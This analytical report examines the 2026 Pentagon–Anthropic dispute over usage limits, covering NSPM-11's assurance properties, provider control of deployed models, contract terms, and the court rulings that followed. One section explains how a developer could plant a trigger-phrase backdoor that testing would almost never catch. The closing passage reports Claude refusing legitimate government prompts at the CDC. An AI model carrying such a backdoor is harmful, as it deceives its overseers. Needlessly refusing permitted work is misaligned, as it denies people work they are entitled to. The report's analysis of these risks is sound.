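A model that refuses fewer requests will also more readily help people who would misuse it, such as a bribed employee or an intruder with a stolen password. A single refusal rate doesn't show whether the model refused the right requests, so testers need one set of prompts with legitimate tasks it should do and another with requests it should still refuse.

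Emil Michael seems to accept part of this reasoning. In June 2026 he said that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models, and expressed concern about the release of what he called "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He wants caution in the models that companies release but freedom in the ones the Pentagon uses, which is consistent if the difference depends on who the user is. Versions like Claude Gov are based on the same reasoning.

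### What NSPM-11 requires of a model

In June 2026 Trump widened the requirements beyond bias and refusals. The assurance pillar of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires AI systems to have four properties. The examples here apply the memorandum's definitions of these properties to a model that summarises supply reports.

| Property | NSPM-11's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | The model gets the quantities right in ordinary reports every day |
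| Robustness | The ability to keep performing "under a variety of circumstances", even ones that the system was not meant for | It still works on a garbled report, or one that an enemy has altered |
| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives | Engineers can make it put ammunition shortages first |
| Controllability | The ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed | Staff can see a wrong total, stop the model and fix the plan |

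A model can have some of these properties without the others. One that works perfectly on clean reports but fails on damaged ones is reliable but not robust. The definition of steerability doesn't specify who steers the model. The provider shapes most of a model's behaviour during training, and the department can adjust it afterwards with written instructions or extra training on its own data. If the two want different things, a highly steerable model will follow whichever of them has the means to steer it.

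Trump addressed that concern in the same pillar, with the rule that no company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies are to enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", but it concerns what a company is *able* to do. A provider that promises never to switch off a model can still do so, although the contract may give the government a remedy afterwards. Running the model on servers that the provider cannot reach removes that ability.

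### What a provider can do after delivery

The fear that a provider might interfere during an operation was central to the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. On 2 March 2026 Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and the head of its government business. Both had an interest in reassuring the court, but the government, which had every reason to contradict them, offered no evidence against their technical account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded these facts as undisputed in August:

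- A deployed model is static. It cannot change or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems.
- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the department's staff enter.
- Nobody can update a Claude model as they would ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department decides when to deploy it.

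A model is static because its weights stay the same while it answers questions, although a conversation affects the answers within it. Michael's word "drift" fits a different problem, which is that a model's accuracy can fall when conditions change but its weights don't. For example, if an enemy fields a new type of radar, a model trained before then may misidentify it.

The government's argument changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic.

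Systems set up in this way already met much of NSPM-11's demand before Trump made it. A provider could decline to supply the next model, but the current one would keep running. But in an ordinary commercial service, the provider runs the servers, so it can change or withdraw a model whenever it likes. A company that both makes a model and operates the cloud in which the Pentagon uses it, as Google does, may have more power over the model than Anthropic had. Cloud companies that host other developers' models are also "commercial entities" under NSPM-11. The department would need to examine each arrangement separately to know whether it complies.

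Keeping the provider out also has drawbacks. If a static model starts failing in a crisis or refuses a legitimate task, staff can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, but correcting the model itself has to wait until the provider has trained a replacement and the department has tested it. Because Anthropic can't see the prompts, it can learn about mistakes or misuse only if the department reports them.

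### What training can hide

The government later worried that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivery. This is a much more serious technical problem than a remote off switch, because the customer receives the trained model without having seen the training. A frontier model contains an enormous quantity of numbers, and nobody can read them to find out everything the model will do. A developer, or an intruder at the developer, could in principle train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then give wrong answers.

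The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this danger is not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and many software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim it had found any.

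Anthropic's evidence that the department's tests were thorough went unanswered, which was enough to decide the point in court. It does not prove that the tests would catch a fault that someone had deliberately hidden. Suppose that a fault appears in a share *p* of all prompts, and that testers try *n* prompts typical of real use. Then

*chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

With 3,000 test prompts, a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of showing up. A fault triggered by a secret phrase found in one prompt in a billion has about a three-in-a-million chance. Such testing is good at finding common mistakes but very poor at finding sabotage by someone who planned for the test.

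The documents that Vought listed help a little, since they describe a model's training and standing instructions. But the provider writes them, and a saboteur would be unlikely to disclose the secret phrase. Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Open-weight models give the department the weights, which helps specialists study how a model works but doesn't reveal everything that went into its training.

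The department could also do more of the training itself. Stanley told Congress of plans for national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each, which could train the largest models on classified data. Smaller regional centres would adapt models to local needs such as foreign dialects. Adapting a commercial model gives only partial control, because the adapted model keeps much of what the provider trained into it. Training from scratch would give the department full control over the process, but it would be very expensive, and the department would have to trust its own engineers and contractors.

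### What testing can detect

Before the department approved a new Claude model, department staff and the cloud companies tested it without Anthropic's supervision. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Such tests can reveal factual errors, needless refusals and tasks that the new model does worse than earlier ones.

Agents need longer tests because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. To see whether the system is robust in NSPM-11's sense, testers also have to attack it, for example by planting false instructions in a document the model will read.

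In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies sought a system to do all this at scale. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that they wanted an "evaluation harness", in a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that connects to a model, runs the tests and records the scores. They asked for tests with people in the loop, tests of agents and adversarial tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the notice's aim of assessing new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released".

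A harness is only as useful as the benchmarks it runs, and few benchmarks exist for military work. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that only about 2% of the benchmarking studies in a large online archive of research papers dealt with defence, and most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The CDAO has published detailed testing guidelines, but CSIS found that they lacked an active repository of benchmarks. GAO reports that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Many of those need their own tests, since a model that scores well on supply reports may still be poor at recognising a tank. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose jobs include testing and monitoring, was already short of staff.

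In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to give priority to research on the four properties and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. A test range would let operators try a model in a realistic exercise for days or weeks and find faults that a list of separate prompts would miss. It would still be poor at detecting a secret trigger. The department would do better to limit the damage from such a trigger by having a person, or a model from a different company, check the most important answers.

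## Permission for any lawful use

Providers set rules about what customers may do with their models. The Pentagon asks them to accept a contract term called "any lawful use", or in some contracts "all lawful purposes". The term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the provider's usage policy prohibits it.

The term removes only the restrictions that go further than the law. Using a model to commit fraud would still be prohibited because fraud is illegal, but a rule against designing weapons would no longer apply to the armed forces, which may lawfully design them. The version that the department put to Anthropic in autumn 2025 also covered contractors and subcontractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so it would have applied to Claude inside other companies' software.

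The law still binds military users, but some of its limits are much easier for the government to change than others.

| Limit | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts interpret the text |
| Statutes | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act; the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops to enforce domestic law | Congress |
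| Laws of war | The ban on deliberately attacking civilians | States together, through treaties and long practice |
| Executive orders | Order 12333 on intelligence activities | The President |
| Department directives | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Defense Department |

The President and the department can rewrite the last two kinds of rule without asking Congress or the provider. A company that accepts any lawful use therefore agrees in advance to some uses that may become lawful later.

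### The talks with Anthropic

The department made its demand during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions. The court's account doesn't list the ones it gave up, but by January 2026 the policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company kept two limits that had always been in its terms for the department, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person deciding.

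From 4 December 2025, Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over these limits by email and traded draft wording. Amodei thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. On 15 January he sent Michael detailed proposals, which he said were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not a wish to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

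Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" in emails described in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the department recognised no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This is a fair practical objection, because a missile battery that protects a fleet also helps it attack. Financial disclosures showed that Michael held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but this does not weaken the objection.

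Michael was also worried about emergencies. According to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), he asked Amodei in early December about a case in which Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, and the answer outraged him. In a later court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

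Relying on a phone call would be hopeless with missiles minutes away. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and the two sides could have written a standing exception for missile defence into the contract.

The department said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported. If that was true, the two limits would have had little practical effect on the department beyond arguments over borderline cases. Anthropic had reason to want more than a statement of intent, because officials leave and their successors may want something else. By mid-February neither side had changed its position on the two limits, and Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the 24th.

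### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published parts of it the next day. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither the company nor the government would release the whole contract.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract wording is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance clause similarly barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and orders it had just cited.

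On 2 March OpenAI and the department added stronger wording that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them through personal data it has bought. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the clause does not cover Americans whose records an analyst picks up while pursuing a foreign target. A government lawyer might also argue that the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", reduces the clause to what the law already forbids, although the two sides would then have had little reason to add it.

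Google's terms are known mainly through press reports. The company amended its contract in late April to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon's New AI Deal with Google* reports that the contract describes the technology as not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. This wording is much weaker than a ban on those uses. The deal also denies Google a veto, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

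In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But it later allowed the government to use its general model for any lawful purpose.

xAI already had an agreement for classified work when Google signed, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) noted. Tom's Hardware describes it as granting broad access, but there is no published text to compare with OpenAI's.

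| Provider | General permission | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (position in the talks) | All lawful uses except two | Forbidden | Forbidden | Anthropic cannot enforce its policy technically |
| OpenAI (published excerpts) | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
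| Google (press reports) | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" | "Not intended" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI (press reports) | Broad classified access | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The contrast between OpenAI's and Google's technical safeguards comes from Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### Whether the other safeguards bind the government

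OpenAI relies heavily on protections outside the permission clause. It runs the model in the cloud and doesn't install it on devices such as drones. It operates its own classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and can help block them, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

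A classifier can block a request even if the user doesn't know the contract's terms. Anthropic had no comparable control in Claude Gov, because it couldn't see the department's prompts or switch the model off. By OpenAI's account, the department accepted from OpenAI a stronger practical means of blocking its requests than the one it had refused from Anthropic. It may have done so because OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use in writing. The unpublished parts of the contract could also limit OpenAI's discretion.

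A classifier imposes no duty on the government, though. If OpenAI relaxes it, or the department gives the work to another supplier, the protection ends without anyone breaking the contract. The classifier may also conflict with the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which says that no company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the armed forces depend on. Read literally, that rule fits a classifier controlled by the provider much better than it fits Anthropic's limits, which were only written terms. An agency could answer that it knew about the classifier and approved it, but the memorandum doesn't make clear whether approval excuses blocking a system or only modifying it.

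OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. The published wording supports this only in part. It gives Directive 3000.09 a date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years beside the surveillance statutes are part of their names, and Congress has amended those statutes many times. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, but a sentence fixing every rule as of the signing date would have been safer.

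The written promises bind the government as any contract does, and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the department broke them. But it would first have to discover the breach, which is hard on a secret network even with cleared staff present. Terminating would also mean losing the business and risking the treatment that Anthropic received. The Americans whom the surveillance clause protects are not parties to the contract and would probably never know if the clause were broken.

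### Civilian agencies

The General Services Administration drafted a parallel clause for civilian agencies and later removed it. That clause was in one way more demanding than the military term, because it would have required the model to answer requests that the military term only permits the customer to make.

Some civilian departments face similar pressure through NSPM-11, which covers any agency that uses national security systems. The memorandum contains no "any lawful use" clause, but Crowell & Moring describe it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", and Klare reads it similarly. Their reading is plausible given the dispute with Anthropic, although the text requires repeated conduct at odds with its four pillars before contracts are ended, none of which mentions usage policies.

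### The case for leaving the decision to the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the country uses force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes over part of that decision.
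3. Voters can't remove the supplier's executives, and commanders may not have time to consult them.
4. A supplier should therefore not restrict lawful uses.

Both sides accept the first premise. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. Michael disputed the claim about objections, citing a question an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the court's order identifies no attempt to stop it.

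The second premise is weaker. A veto stops an action, whereas a company that won't sell a model for some purpose leaves the government free to use another model or none. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The premise becomes much stronger once commanders depend on a single model, because they may have no substitute for months. The government could respond by banning limits, but it could equally settle the limits before the software spreads and keep a second supplier ready.

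Congress is elected too, and lawmakers have been considering their own limits. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of this year's defence authorisation bill would forbid the armed forces to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it doesn't define. If Congress passed these provisions, they would restrict every provider's model, including one supplied for any lawful use, without any company having to ask for them. This would answer Hegseth's objection about unelected executives, but Axios judged in April that Congress was far from agreeing on such rules.

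### The case for limits

Amodei makes three arguments for limits: the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do, models aren't reliable enough for some tasks, and a company may choose what it sells.

The third is the easiest to defend. Amodei accepted that the department could choose contractors "most aligned with their vision", and the judge agreed that the department could pick its vendor. It seems fair that the seller should also be free to refuse a deal. But this freedom would equally protect a company that refused to let its model help defend an ally, so it doesn't show that a particular limit is wise.

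Amodei wrote in February 2026 that "today" frontier models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, while conceding that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Models have improved a great deal since then, so his claim may no longer hold. He gave no error rates, so it's unclear how far Claude fell short or what result would justify lifting the limit. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but Amodei said the department had not accepted.

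A limit tied to a test would have been easier to defend than an open-ended one. A joint test would have combined Anthropic's better knowledge of how its models fail with the Pentagon's better knowledge of what a weapon has to do and how often people make mistakes doing the same job.

The claim about outdated law is best judged on a particular use.

### Bought data on Americans

Data brokers sell records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little by itself. Amodei wrote that the government can buy such records about Americans without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

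This changes the effect of the law, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile. At 250 working days a year, one analyst would take 4,000 years to profile a million people. If a model needs a minute per person, 1,000 copies running at once would finish in about 17 hours. The rules on buying the records are the same in both cases, but when analysts had to do the work, the cost of their labour protected nearly everyone from being profiled.

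An "any lawful use" clause permits this profiling as long as the purchase and the analysis are legal. Anthropic's limit forbids it. It was unclear whether OpenAI's original wording did, because "private information" might not include records that anyone can buy. The 2 March addition explicitly names bought data, which closes most of that gap if the tracking is deliberate. NSPM-11 doesn't prevent this profiling, because it bars only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.

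OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, while Amodei told Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance. Both could be right if the department doesn't count the analysis of bought records as surveillance. A contract therefore has to name the practice, because the word "surveillance" alone wouldn't resolve the dispute. Late in the talks, the department proposed removing a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", according to Coinlive's summary of an internal Amodei memo. If this second-hand version of one side's account is accurate, the department objected to the wording that would have settled the question.

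The department's best reply is that officers hunting a foreign spy ring may need to use purchased records about some Americans, and a vague ban on "mass" surveillance could make them hesitate. Amodei says he supports lawful counterintelligence, so the contract could have defined "mass" by the number of people involved or required a named suspect. The case for limits is stronger in this example because the people at risk have no say in the contract, and officials rarely need to profile a million of them so urgently that they can't ask Congress or a court first.

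### A weapon that selects its own targets

The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The original text defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

The directive doesn't ban such weapons. It requires testing and, unless a weapon is exempt, a review by senior officials before development and again before use in the field. It also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may be able to exercise that judgment when launching a weapon, without approving each shot. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive,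 which sets out how to approve weapons that need no further human action.

Suppose a commander sends a drone over a battlefield to find and destroy tanks, and a frontier model chooses which ones to attack. If the drone has passed its reviews and complies with the laws of war, the use is lawful, and a provider that accepted the Pentagon's clause has agreed to it. Anthropic's limit would forbid this use, but OpenAI's clause probably wouldn't, because department policy doesn't require a person to control each attack in this case.

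OpenAI relies instead on keeping its model in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. That is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone whose radio link works.

Anthropic's limit also allowed Claude to help with attacks as long as people made the decisions. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but a person approving suggestions in rapid succession may exercise very little judgment. In the first days of the war, American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated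 data.

The legal distinction between a weapon that needs approval and one that doesn't is therefore a poor guide to the danger. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The department would then have to review the software that recommends targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of completely rewriting them.

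In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. He also ordered the department to review the directive every year. The deadline for the update has passed without a published version, so the 2023 text still stands as public policy. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Gallego (2026) also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or flights.

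Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have that incentive, since none wants a drone that attacks its own side, but it probably protects American soldiers better than it protects foreign civilians. Horowitz still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

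The department has a better case on this weapon than on bought data. It has a review process designed for the purpose, and its officers know more than a software company about how a strike can go wrong. But the department can relax that process in any annual revision, and a provider would have no right to object under an "any lawful use" clause. A provider that wants a person to approve each attack needs to write that condition into its contract, without tying it to department policy.

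## What a ministry can do when a provider refuses

A ministry may refuse to sign a contract with a provider that insists on its own limits. It can then respond in at least five ways, ranked here by how much of the provider's freedom each takes away.

| Response | Effect on the company | In the dispute with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Buy elsewhere | Loses future sales to the ministry | The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI |
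| End the contract | Loses its current income from the ministry | Hegseth allowed at most six more months of service |
| Bar it from sensitive systems | Also loses military sales made through other contractors | Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws |
| Pressure its other customers | Loses private business unrelated to defence | Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with it |
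| Compel supply | Keeps the income but can't refuse the work | Hegseth threatened this but did not do it |

A ranking by money would look different, because a company forced to supply its product at least gets paid. But Anthropic said that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it probably preferred to lose the sale.

The two mildest responses gave the Pentagon little leverage. Its direct agreement with Anthropic was small, and much of the department had got Claude through Palantir's software. Threatening to switch providers also put little pressure on Anthropic, because Dario Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

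### From the ultimatum to the designations

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering.

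He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

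The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it can override the limits a provider sets in its contract. An order to ignore Anthropic's two limits would have been simple to carry out, because they existed only in the contract. If Claude itself had declined a task, the government would have needed Anthropic to train a different model, and it is much less clear that a law about priority orders can make a company design a new product.

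The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the act is for things the country needs, while a supply chain designation treats a product as a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, took the combination as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth could partly answer that a department can need a product and still distrust its maker, and that the distrust matters more as the dependence grows. But that argument supports finding a second supplier quickly much better than it supports forcing the distrusted one to keep supplying.

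Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period.

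A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements, and Amazon, a military contractor, from hosting Anthropic's models.

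Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and State Department staff received an internal instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

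In his memo of 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but he was still trying to make a deal. On the morning of 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws with different tests

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The challenge under section 3252 of title 10 went to the federal trial court in San Francisco. Congress reserved challenges under section 4713 of title 41 for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which issued its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

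| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on threats to defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
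| Warning to the company | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

The courts also differed over whether to suspend the government's actions while they decided. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media orders, but left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against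 judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

### Why the San Francisco court struck the designation down

Lin first decided that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as section 3252 defines one. She read the statute as covering hidden acts, such as inserting malicious code, by someone hostile to the United States. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why. She reasoned that if stubbornness in negotiations made a supplier an adversary, Congress's limits on the Secretary's power would mean nothing.

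The department had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the department's negotiator in the contract talks. Michael said that his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation. Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but did not record that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires.

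A separate assessor might have caught the mistaken claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The government later dropped that claim in court.

Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids. The finding rests on the order of events and on what officials wrote. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and the record contains no supply chain concern about it before the dispute became public. Only one document in the designation file predates the posts, a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

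The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. This is a serious point because it offers a reason for the department's action other than the company's speech. But the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had been ready to drop the designation if the company signed. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

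Anthropic defeated Hegseth's order to other companies most easily, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his powers in ordering agencies to stop using Claude, but she still barred agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other one

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security. The outcome then depended mostly on the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, the majority defined "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to "decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The test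 was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

On that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk if it uses its control over its model to withhold some functions from the government, even if it announces the restriction in advance.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government". In her opinion she argued that Congress had written the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. The statute lists sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction before "otherwise manipulate". Judges often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it, so "otherwise manipulate" probably covers only similar acts.

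One reply is that Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs in the same list, which suggests that it knew how to require malice and did not require it everywhere. "Any person" is also plainly broader than "an adversary". Because the two statutes are worded differently, both rulings can be right about their own statutes, at least on the definition.

Henderson's objection about consequences is harder to answer. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Suppose a mapping company's licence allows 500 users and its software locks out the 501st. The company has controlled its product so as to decline access, which fits the statute's wording. An agency head would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that nothing milder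 would work. Those two findings would be almost the only limits on the power, and in Anthropic's case Hegseth made the second in one sentence. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the statutes' different wording explains less of that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had found that the refusal alone would not have led to the government's actions. She was reviewing the two social media posts as well as a designation, and the posts contain most of the open hostility. But the same Secretary made both designations on the same day, after the same events.

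The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the department should have told Anthropic its reasons before acting, because nothing about the case was urgent. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. Anthropic did not receive an answer to its request for reconsideration until early June, about three months after the exclusion took effect. In August the same appeals court had required notice before the Pentagon could label Hesai a "Chinese military company". The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice for an urgent security need, which may explain the difference.

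### Had built-in restrictions stopped government work?

Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin's order describes one such incident, in which Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The courts may partly be counting the same refusals differently, since several refused prompts can count as one incident or as several occasions.

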